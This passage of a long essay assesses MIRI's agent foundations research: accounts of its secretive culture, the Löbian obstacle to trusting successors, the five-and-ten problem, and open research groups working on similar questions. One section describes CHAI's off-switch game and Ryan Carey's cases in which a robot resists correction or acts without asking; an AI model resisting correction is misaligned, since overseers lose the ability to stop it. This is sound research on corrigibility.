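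Sabien found some of the other complaints believable. He said that he had a relatively secure position and was not very alert to social pressure, so a junior colleague might have felt pressure he missed. He also considered MIRI and CFAR extremely different places and disliked people lumping them together. In a comment that Taylor quoted in *Occupational Infohazards*, Salamon admitted to withholding information at CFAR to keep more control over people. That supports some of what people said about CFAR but is not evidence about how MIRI ran its research.

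### How far to trust the witnesses

People who leave an organization unhappy have more reason to write about it than people who were content. Suppose that one employee in five has a bad time, and that those who do are four times as likely to publish an account. Then the share of accounts that are negative is

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5.

Half of the published accounts could be negative even if four out of five employees had been content. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of what MIRI was like for most people, though this doesn't make any single account less accurate.

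People who stay on good terms have the opposite bias. Sabien said he and CFAR had an ordinary unspoken truce not to disparage each other. Kosoy disclosed at the start of her reply that she received money from MIRI. Taylor also had some reason to hold back. She wanted to stay on good terms with her old social network, and someone at an organization that had funded her group had told her the group would be more likely to get money if she wrote fewer "accusatory" posts, though she was not sure she believed this.

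Another commenter, who felt that Taylor had twice misrepresented them, argued that she should present her interpretations as her own and not as what people said. Her willingness to make corrections makes her more credible overall, but several of those corrections concerned this kind of mistake. Her account is therefore more reliable on events she witnessed and objected to at the time, such as the rule between colleagues, than on other people's motives. Yudkowsky and others complained that her first post left out important information, but the missing information concerned her personal difficulties, not MIRI's rules on research.

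### Did the environment reduce MIRI's output?

Taylor wrote in 2021 that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She added that she had become disillusioned and might be overestimating the change as a result, and that she was not sure how to separate any decline from her own disillusionment. Another participant agreed that something substantial had changed at MIRI around 2017 and that something important was lost, but did not say what.

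Her view of the public work is a matter of judgment. Logical induction came out in 2016, and MIRI published no comparable mathematical result afterward, but *Embedded Agency* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* were probably more widely understood than it was. She had little direct evidence about the private work because she learned almost nothing about it before she left. MIRI's own verdict in 2020 was consistent with hers, at least for the new research directions.

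Taylor may be right about the decline, but MIRI also began those new directions in 2017. They were largely private and much less likely to produce papers, so MIRI would have published less even if people had worked just as well as before. MIRI also lost Taylor, who had worked on some of its better papers. She did not give one clear reason for leaving, but if the conflicts she described contributed, the working environment was partly why MIRI lost an experienced researcher.

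The best evidence that the environment affected research is that Taylor found MIRI a good place to do research for two years and then a bad one. Researchers who do not know what their colleagues are doing can easily duplicate work or miss a connection, and someone who feels responsible for catastrophe whenever she publishes will probably publish less. But Taylor gave no example of two researchers unknowingly working on the same problem, or of a theorem delayed because nobody could ask about it. Garrabrant and his colleagues continued to publish on agent foundations after she left, so the environment did not stop such work altogether.

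The clearest example in her account of work held back by secrecy is a post she wanted to write about when AI would arrive. She published similar forecasting work after leaving MIRI and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. The post was not about agent foundations, but the example suggests that the pressure to keep quiet extended well beyond the technical results MIRI had the best reason to protect.

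## What made the problems hard, however the group was run?

MIRI would have faced the same mathematical problems even if it had been happier and more open. Two of its best-known puzzles, trust in a successor and the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, have been public since 2013 or earlier, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle in both. People inside and outside MIRI have been trying to overcome it ever since, so secrecy alone cannot explain how little they have settled.

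### The Löbian obstacle

Consider an agent that acts only on proof. It uses a formal system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same T. Because the agent can read the successor's code, it can prove that the successor never takes an action *a* without first finding a proof. With □ for "T proves that", this is

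successor takes *a* → □(*a* is safe).

The agent wants to know something slightly different:

successor takes *a* → *a* is safe.

To get from one line to the other, it has to prove

□(*a* is safe) → *a* is safe.

Although the agent relies on T for everything it does, Löb's theorem prevents it from assuming in general that whatever T proves is true. By the theorem, if T can prove that P is true whenever T proves P, then T can already prove P. So T can prove that a proof of an action's safety would make the action safe only if T already proves the action safe. The agent would have to check each of its successor's actions in advance, which would make the successor of little use.

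The agent cannot adopt trust in T as a general rule either, because the rule would cover false statements such as 0 = 1. T would then prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. From that it could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to the ability to form sentences about one's own beliefs, combined with three modest rules: an agent believes whatever it can derive, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it believes them. Standard logics of knowledge and belief add a further assumption, such as that the agent never believes a contradiction, and this makes them inconsistent for an agent that reflects on itself. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The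 paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

### Partial solutions to the trust problem

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. If an agent reasons in a formal system T plus an axiom that T is sound, it can trust any successor that reasons in T. But that successor can trust only agents that reason in something weaker still. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each asserting the soundness of the system before it, can have a hundred generations of descendants before the line stops. Fallenstein and Kumar's software for self-reference, which an outside reviewer admired in 2016, likewise used up one assumption per round. This is awkward for a theory of self-improvement, because each generation has to trust less than its parent did.

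The mathematician Nik Weaver took another approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), using a notion of "assertibility" that let one agent accept another's judgment about a particular action. Self-modification was harder, because the agent has to vouch for every judgment its successor might make. Weaver suggested letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting the parts of its code it may rewrite.

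Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but this leaves open how an agent can trust its later self. Demski and colleagues took up that question by asking when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would have no wish to modify itself. The theory tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. If the agent chooses its plan for every situation at once, the proof that it has no such wish takes only a few lines. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later self to trust.

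A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability *p*, then pressing red is worth 5*p* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *p*). It will press red whenever *p* is above two-thirds, and will miss out on the larger prize. Such an agent has good reason to rewrite itself, so any proof that it won't want to must assume that it faces no problems like this.

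Demski and his co-authors made that assumption and proved a theorem about an agent that knows its later choices will come from the same procedure, but not what they will be. They also had to assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one situation, and that the agent knows in advance how good its later choice will be. They compared the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They described their results as sketches and said there was a long way to go before anyone could get significant practical advice from tiling theorems.

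A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about chess-like foresight. If the agent misjudges its later choices by at most ε, the conclusion still holds to within ε, and for an agent that keeps learning, the average error shrinks to zero. This is progress, but an average is a weak guarantee when one mistake can be fatal, because the average error would also shrink to zero for an agent that made a disastrous modification in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The follow-up still assumes something about how the agent's choices in different situations relate to one another. Dropping that assumption means either settling for less than the best outcome or requiring the agent to explore.

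### Repairs to the five-and-ten problem

An agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten by searching for proofs about its own choice can take the five because it has proved that taking the ten would get it nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is logically valid but useless as a guide to action. People have suggested many repairs, but most of them reintroduce the problem elsewhere.

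For example, the agent could act on the shortest proof it finds. This works in a simple world, where the proofs that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10 are very short. In a world that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict, those proofs get longer. The spurious proof hardly does, because it bypasses the world's complicated workings, so the agent takes the five again.

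An agent that uses conditional probabilities needs some doubt about its own behavior, because calculating the expected value of an action it is sure it won't take would mean dividing by zero. But doubt does not make its estimates sensible. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, since a damaged agent would do other foolish things too. It may go left for that reason alone, without knowing anything about the path on the right.

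An agent that occasionally tries each action at random can learn what its actions lead to, if it faces similar choices often enough. This helps little when a choice comes only once or when the wrong action would be catastrophic.

The agent could also be willing to defy proofs about what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents this as a dilemma, because an agent that obeys such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones and an agent that defies them is vulnerable to a problem called Troll Bridge. In that problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because the agent's reasoning is inconsistent. Otherwise, crossing is safe and worthwhile. The agent supposes it can prove that crossing is bad. If it crossed anyway, its reasoning would have to be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would be bad. The agent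 has now shown that if it can prove crossing is bad, then crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing is bad. So it never crosses, even though crossing would be safe for a consistent agent.

All these repairs lack a definition of what would happen if an agent did something that it provably does not do. Garrabrant informally conjectured that the lengths of proofs could provide one, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case where the idea fails. But because the conjecture has no exact wording, someone has to judge whether the counterexample refutes the idea itself or only one way of stating it.

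### Three kinds of difficulty

**Proving a stated theorem** is the ordinary work of mathematics, and agent foundations has had some clear successes at it. One of them, in the version that *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains to mathematicians, involves two programs that read each other's source code before a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Neither seems to have a way to start the proof, but by Löb's theorem both find it and cooperate.

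Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky proved this for programs with no limit on their search. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the result to programs with limited time and memory, under assumptions about how efficiently the proof system works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaced one of those assumptions with a theorem. Each advance had a definite goal, and any competent logician could check whether the proof met it.

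**Finding the right statement** of a problem is a different task, and it has not yet been done for the five-and-ten problem. In its 2018 announcement, MIRI wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that it did not yet know how to do this for the alignment problem. Mathematicians in better-established fields have this difficulty too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that his second-best theorem was "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the preliminaries right. Even Paul Erdős, who was famous for posing problems, sometimes stated them unclearly. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of such problems when he compiled a public list of Erdős's problems.

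**Knowing whether a result matters** for real AI systems is harder still. The cooperation theorem is about programs that are completely transparent to each other, and nobody knows how closely advanced AI systems will resemble such programs. Developers might learn nothing about the systems they train from a tiling theorem, even if it is correct and well stated.

Only proofs can be tested well from outside. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and software such as Lean can check it line by line. But *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* emphasizes that a proof assistant cannot guarantee that a statement means what its author intended. Testing the theory's relevance directly would require building very advanced AI with and without it and seeing which version went wrong, and the result might come too late to use. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that people had to judge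 its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations.

Without a test, researchers have to rely on one another's judgment. Suppose a critic can tell a good definition from a bad one 70 percent of the time. Three critics who think independently and go by majority vote will be right about 78 percent of the time, and five about 84 percent. Five critics who learned the subject from the same person and share his blind spots may do no better than one. Insularity therefore does more harm when a group is choosing definitions than when it is checking proofs, although outside reviewers did find gaps in at least one of MIRI's proofs.

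Criticizing a definition is also harder than pointing out a gap in a proof, because the critic must first understand what confusion the author hoped to clear up. That can take as long as the 100 hours that Daniel Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda. The author can then reply that the critic has missed the point, and will sometimes be right. Publishing more would have given MIRI more potential critics, but few would have been willing to do that much work.

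### Did MIRI study the wrong kind of system?

A rival explanation is that deep learning made the theory largely irrelevant. MIRI's theoretical agents have goals, beliefs and rules of inference that can be written down and used in proofs. Developers trained large neural networks, and nobody can reliably determine such a network's goals. For example, Demski's tiling theorem applies to agents that follow updateless decision theory, but no one knows how to check whether a network follows it. If this explanation is right, a better-run MIRI would have proved better theorems, but they would still have had little relevance to the systems developers built.

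Bill Hibbard raised a related objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He pointed out that an agent that acts on proofs still has to assume how likely different environments are and how reliable its memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that advanced AI would reason by proving theorems. MIRI was still publishing when it received this criticism, and the critics had read its papers, so a lack of feedback cannot be why it carried on.

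MIRI's theory does not make trained networks safer if nobody can apply it to them. MIRI's defenders can reply that it wanted deconfusion and never expected developers to build AI out of its theorems. In 2018 it wrote that people could reach AGI by trial and error without understanding it, and it feared that the resulting systems would pursue targets different from the ones their developers trained them toward. The success of deep learning is therefore close to the danger MIRI described. This supports MIRI's reason for wanting a theory, but not the particular theory it had.

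A stronger reply is that many of the problems come from self-reference and would arise in any sufficiently capable system. Demski and Garrabrant noted that the mistake in the five-and-ten problem has a more general form, in which an agent wrongly believes an action is bad, avoids it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the belief. A system that learns from experience can make this mistake without proving anything.

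Some recent work supports the defenders. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a theory of how agents learn in a world that contains other learning agents. It uses reflective oracles, which MIRI lists among its contributions. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines the limits of verifying that a modified system is better than the original, and treats the Löbian obstacle and tiling as related work.

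*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support to each side. It names the Löbian obstacle as one of two formal barriers to AI systems that improve themselves, but it replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. An engineer who doesn't need certainty can do the same, but must still trust something that one cannot predict in detail. Demski, in the comments under *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, called this the central difficulty of tiling, and deep learning makes it more pressing.

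The deep learning explanation therefore applies most strongly to work that relies on formal proof, such as the original tiling problem, and less strongly to the questions behind that work. Other theorists have used MIRI's ideas, which suggests that some of those ideas were well stated, but not that they will help anyone align a trained network.

### Cheap proofs as a test

In 2026 AI made many theorems much easier to prove, which gives researchers a new way to find out why a problem has stayed open. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes the first few months. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Soon afterward, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major open problems.

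Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, noted that other models could have solved some of these problems earlier if anyone had pointed them in the right direction. He thought the barrier was often just asking the right question. Asking was not enough for every problem, at least on a small budget. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, or about two problems.

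Researchers in agent foundations got less out of AI at first. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, one of them wrote that language models worked best as an improved search engine and were "almost always useless" for anything novel. When someone asked about newer models, a colleague who was testing them replied that it was too early to tell.

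The newer models then helped settle two open questions about "natural latents", which are summaries of what separate observations have in common. Temperature, for instance, summarizes what two samples of gas from the same tank share. Two researchers had offered a bounty on each question. One question was whether, whenever there is a good summary that involves some chance, there is also one that follows entirely from the data and has errors at most some fixed number of times as large. The two researchers once thought they had proved this, with 9 as the number, but colleagues found a flaw in the proof.

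After about a month of experiments with language models, one of the two questions had a proof that Lean accepted, with 1,771 in place of 9. Other people and their models soon brought the number below 7, and a computer calculation showed that it has to be above 2. An independent researcher used AI to find a counterexample to the other. The bounty was $500 for a proof and a smaller amount for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it also ruled out similar conjectures. One of the researchers who had offered the bounty judged this counterexample worth $300. A proof checker could confirm that the conjecture was false, but someone still had to judge how much of the idea behind it was still viable.

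For the summaries, the proof really had been an obstacle, and AI removed that obstacle. But the first version of the proof was so ugly that its author declined to write it out in prose. A researcher who spent heavily on improving the result did not consider it especially important to the wider program. He wanted a cleaner version of the theorem, but an AI model showed that the one he had described was false, so he looked for a weaker one.

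Resolution, where Demski and Garrabrant now work, has used AI on a larger scale. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a Resolution researcher had a team of agents write a computer-checked version of the resolution of singularities, a known result in geometry that may help explain how trained networks generalize. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. But the agents followed a 112-page plan that stuck closely to existing literature, and agent foundations has no such literature for its central questions.

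AI does not appear to have settled tiling or the five-and-ten problem in this way. That could mean the mathematics is very deep, or that nobody has given an AI an exact statement to prove. Demski and his co-authors, for example, conjectured that "some version" of certain assumptions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but a person has to choose that version before a prover can begin.

As more people try, the results should help to separate the three kinds of difficulty.

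| Outcome | Where the main difficulty probably lies |
|---|---|
| AI proves an exactly stated conjecture, and researchers quickly build on it | It was in the proof |
| AI proves it, and researchers realize that they wanted a different theorem | In finding the right statement |
| AI proves it, researchers are satisfied, and developers cannot use it | In its relevance to real systems |
| Strong provers repeatedly fail on an exactly stated conjecture | Still in the proof, or the conjecture may be undecidable |
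| Nobody can state the problem exactly enough to try | In finding the right statement |

The original tiling problem would be a good first test for an AI system, because Soares said in 2018 that he had solved it. If the system found a solution in a day, the missing proof would no longer matter much. But the requirement that agents trust their successors without becoming weaker can be formalized in more than one way, and outsiders do not know which version Soares used. His exact statement of the problem could now be more useful to them than his proof. Outsiders cannot run this test on the new research directions, because MIRI has not published the technical problems its researchers were trying to solve.

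## How have researchers working in the open fared on the same problems?

Researchers who published freely also struggled with questions like MIRI's, though some found more collaborators and a clearer audience. Three programs ran at the same time as MIRI's for years: Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to reason about programs without proofs, and research on human preferences at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Former MIRI researchers and a few small groups have also worked in public since 2024. These are the closest thing to a comparison group for MIRI, though they all differ from it in more than openness.

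### Kosoy's learning theory

Most mathematical guarantees for a learner hold only if one of its hypotheses is exactly true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses two players, Alice and Bob, to explain why this assumption can fail when agents interact. Each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some known class and tries to do well against every strategy in that class. But a strategy that does this may not belong to the class itself. If so, at least one player is learning about an opponent that none of its hypotheses describes. This is a version of Emmy's problem in *Embedded Agency*, where the agent is too small to hold a complete model of its world.

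Infra-Bayesianism, the framework Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a hypothesis describe only part of what the world will do. Its simplest test is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees a payoff each time. Suppose the true hypothesis says that arm A pays between 40 and 90 cents on average, depending on the whim of an adversary, and that arm B pays 50 cents. Someone who knew this could be sure of 50 cents a round by choosing B. A learner who has to discover it while playing will earn less at first, and its regret is the shortfall:

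regret = (number of rounds × best guaranteed payoff) − expected earnings.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Kosoy (2024) introduced this setting and proved limits on regret for some natural classes of hypotheses. For a large class, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 units over a million rounds, or a thousandth of a unit per round. But she did not show that a computer could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time.

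Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can. The simpler of their learners plays one arm for a long block of rounds and averages the results to reduce noise. It keeps a region of outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges the region only when an average falls outside it. If every arm has a possible outcome in the region, the learner picks the arm whose worst such outcome is best. Its regret over a million rounds is roughly 10,000 units, and a refined version gets close to the 1,000. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists for those. They called the work a "small step" toward solving alignment.

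Few people outside Kosoy's circle had tried to build anything with the theory. Six years after Kosoy and Appel published the framework, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented what they called the first proof of concept in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent did better in the worst case than standard learning agents when there was no sensible way to assign probabilities to the environment's behavior. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a visible thousand dollars. The test problems were very small, and the paper appeared at a workshop, but the code is public.

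The 15 authors came from more than a dozen universities, through a mentoring program for AI safety research. Their mentor, Paul Rapoport, apparently co-wrote *Understanding Trust* with Demski and Hsia, so the theory reached new people through an insider. Still, they could build the agent only because the definitions were public, and nobody outside MIRI could do the same with its new research directions.

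Kosoy also had regular contact with specialists. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a prominent learning theorist, supervised her thesis, and she is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. She says her doctoral research and her alignment research are the same. She could arrange this because she states her results as regret bounds, which learning theorists know how to judge. Outside reviewers had likewise admired Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-reference because it came in a form they recognized.

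Openness did much less for Kosoy's funding. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher at her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). The group then consisted of her and Appel, and had spent about $400,000 over the preceding year. The request raised nothing and drew no comments, though by October 2026 Pathak also listed CORAL as an affiliation. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommended CORAL "even if the progress isn't what one might hope", but said he had not had time to study the theory. Donors could read all of Kosoy's work, but even a sympathetic adviser relied on trust, much as MIRI's donors had.

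MIRI funded Kosoy as a research associate for years and was still among her funders when she wrote the request, so her record is partly evidence of what MIRI could get by paying for open work.

### Heuristic arguments and human preferences

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on a problem related to the one behind logical induction, and published a long statement of it in 2022. ARC wanted a general way to estimate facts about a program when nobody can prove them. Number theorists already make estimates like this. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 cases. But *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, which doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes brings it to about once in 145. The estimate needs no proof, and anyone who notices another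 pattern can revise it.

ARC hoped to do the same for neural networks. A network might do something catastrophic one time in a billion, which is too rare to find by testing. A good heuristic argument would estimate that rate from the network's internal structure. Researchers can test such a method on events common enough to count, a kind of feedback that tiling theorems lack. In 2022 ARC published the question early, with examples and requirements but no general method.

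ARC has had little trouble being taken seriously. Mowshowitz called it a safe bet for donors, citing its long record of good work. But its reputation would probably have been good even if it had kept its heuristic arguments private, because Christiano had already helped develop the technique of training AI on human judgments, and METR, a leading evaluator of AI systems, began as part of ARC.

CHAI, which the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell founded in 2016, studies how a machine can learn what people want by observing their behavior. That year Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues described the problem as a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. They soon used a similar game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off, a question MIRI had already worked on in its research on AI systems that accept correction.

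Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If it waits and the person allows only good actions, waiting is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the decision to the person. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

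6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2 when *e* is 40 percent, and a robot that expects more mistakes than that will act without asking.

A model this explicit is easy to criticize. In 2017 Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, published cases in which such a robot would resist correction because its programmers had given it wrong beliefs about what people want. For instance, a robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to ask. MIRI's private program went without this kind of exchange with outside critics.

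CHAI framed its question as a game, which turned it into ordinary computer science. A doctoral student can change one assumption, prove a result or run an experiment, and have a paper that reviewers understand. The speakers at CHAI's June 2025 workshop included Michael Wellman on evaluating AI agents with game theory and Nika Haghtalab on whether training AI on people's preferences optimizes for those preferences. Many of these researchers had never been part of MIRI's circle.

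But CHAI also chose a more tractable problem, and mostly left aside trust in successors and reasoning about unproved mathematics. Russell had also written a standard AI textbook and could offer students a degree. CHAI's problem was still conceptually hard. A robot that sees someone lose at chess cannot tell from the moves alone whether the person played badly or wanted to lose. CHAI's experience therefore supports choosing questions that other people can work on as much as it supports publishing the answers.

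### Demski's work on trust after MIRI

When MIRI closed the agent foundations team, Demski lost his salary and asked for monthly donations in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He wanted to work more openly, partly because he thought secrecy had slowed research at MIRI.

Demski did find collaborators. His *Understanding Trust project update*, from early 2026, described a project he ran the previous spring with four less experienced researchers. Two of them, Hsia and Rapoport, became his coauthors on *Understanding Trust*. Other people joined the weekly meetings, which continued after the project ended and stayed open to anyone who asked. He also found funding for 2025 and 2026.

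Demski recorded most of the meetings so that others could learn the research agenda, but he had posted only two of the videos by the time of his update. He disliked listening to himself talk and found the editing difficult. MIRI had cited the time it takes to explain research as one reason for privacy, and his experience is some evidence that this concern was justified.

Demski's results were modest. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works and has known effects. His next paper, *Communication & Trust*, allowed that any action might disrupt the agent's later reasoning, as an extra drink or a night without sleep might disrupt a person's. Demski called this an incremental improvement.

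Abram Demski has since stated the question in a form that newcomers can apply to work on. The page *Abram Demski*, written for prospective students of the MATS training program, describes two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. Demski wants to know when one should trust the other. His public call *Seeking Collaborators* also proposes studying tiling to learn whether an AI would choose to interfere with people's decisions. Neither page offers a solution, but outsiders can now see what would count as one.

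### AFFINE

After the team closed, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and got relatively little. It later organized training, including a month-long program in the Czech Republic in spring 2026, where 30 people studied the hardest parts of alignment. The mentors included Demski and Kosoy.

Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) put the cost of AFFINE's seminar at $179,520, which a private funder agreed to cover that February. AFFINE had also hoped to support about ten of the participants for another 11 months, which would have brought the total to about $1.6 million, but this part was still unfunded in February. After the seminar, three organizers asked for two months of minimum wage to prepare the next one, in Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*. For comparison, the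 Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gave $34.92 million as the expected total for one round of grants across all the fund's causes.

Because AFFINE published its plan, it got criticism before it had spent the money. Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, objected that the organizers had no account of the mental skills that alignment research requires. He said that people he had tried to teach turned to textbooks instead, because learning linear algebra is easier than working on a problem with no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the program, answered that the organizers knew about this danger and that participants first had to learn which approaches had already failed. Mayer later became one of the mentors. By contrast, Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI heard its most useful outside criticism after most of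 its year was over.

*AFFINE a retrospective* reports that a month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. These figures measure satisfaction and contacts. The organizers warned against focusing too much on the numbers, and had not expected new research results from a single month. Whether AFFINE helps solve any of MIRI's problems depends on what the participants do later, and on whether anyone funds their work.

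### Dovetail

Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a group that looks for exact definitions and theorems about agents. He advertised its first fellowship in September 2024, received 14 applications and chose three people to join one who had worked with him before. He wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the fellows had produced explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts. They had no papers because, in his view, they did not yet have results worth a paper.

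They also had little time. Altair had spent about $24,000 of a $60,000 grant on their wages at $25 an hour, which paid for roughly 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. They spent most of that time learning the subject. Altair said it takes about three months to prepare someone for this research, and that he had not produced a result in three years. Secrecy does not explain this slow progress, because Dovetail worked in the open.

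A grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, then let the group expand. Dovetail's 2025 call for applicants listed specific problems, including improving a theorem by other researchers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) had proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, which someone can recover just by observing the agent's choices.

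In a simplified example, an agent can push a door 100 times and must choose between two goals: the door opens more than *k* times, or it opens at most *k* times. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, a good agent will choose the first goal when *k* is 60 and the second when *k* is 80. It will switch at around 70, so its choices reveal the probability without anyone having to look inside the agent.

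The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, removed both assumptions within about three months of joining. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also showed that the agent can be less capable than the earlier theorem required. Richens and colleagues had cautioned that such a theorem proves that the model exists, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. Even so, a new researcher extended a result that outsiders had published and Dovetail had turned into a project.

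Dovetail's list also included one of the questions about natural latents that people settled with the help of AI in 2026. Outsiders could work on it because the two researchers who posed it had published an exact statement of it. This is the best recent example of openness speeding up this kind of work, but someone first had to find a precise question.

### Conferences and grants

Researchers interested in the mathematics of alignment now have more places to meet. Iliad, an umbrella organization for this work, planned a conference for more than 100 people in August 2025, and its confirmed guests included Garrabrant and Jacob Hilton, the head of ARC. For August 2026 it planned for 150 to 200. These conferences cover much more than agent foundations. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a March 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on agent foundations alone, with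 room for about 35 people. MIRI's summer fellowship had 30 places in 2018, so the specialist community is still small.

Larger funders have become interested in alignment theory too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60, in fields that included mathematics and learning theory. AISI offered up to £1 million per project but warned in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. A researcher who wants to spend ten years on tiling still has to find a new source of money every year or two.

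### Insularity without secrecy

Much of this open work still depends on a small circle of people. Demski and Kosoy both taught at AFFINE, and Rapoport connects Demski's project with the one on infra-Bayesian agents. Demski has put much of his hope in a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher. Demski's detailed published review of that theory is real feedback, but it came from someone who had worked on the same problems at the same organization.

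In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Altair said that working with someone he knows is much easier, because he has to vet "a random person from the internet". His open call in 2024 mostly drew people who were already in the agent foundations community or who were applying for anything related to AI. He rejected some applicants because they were clearly not interested in agent foundations. Choosing fellows this way is sensible, but it also favors people who already share the group's outlook.

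David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they tend to say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they do not know how to write such papers, or that they are too busy. None of these reasons is about dangerous ideas. MIRI made similar arguments about time and audience in 2018, and other people evidently make them without any fear of speeding up AI.

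Insularity can waste effort even when all results are public. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing known methods because they do not engage with academic venues. MIRI's convergence paper similarly overlooked earlier work on delayed feedback.

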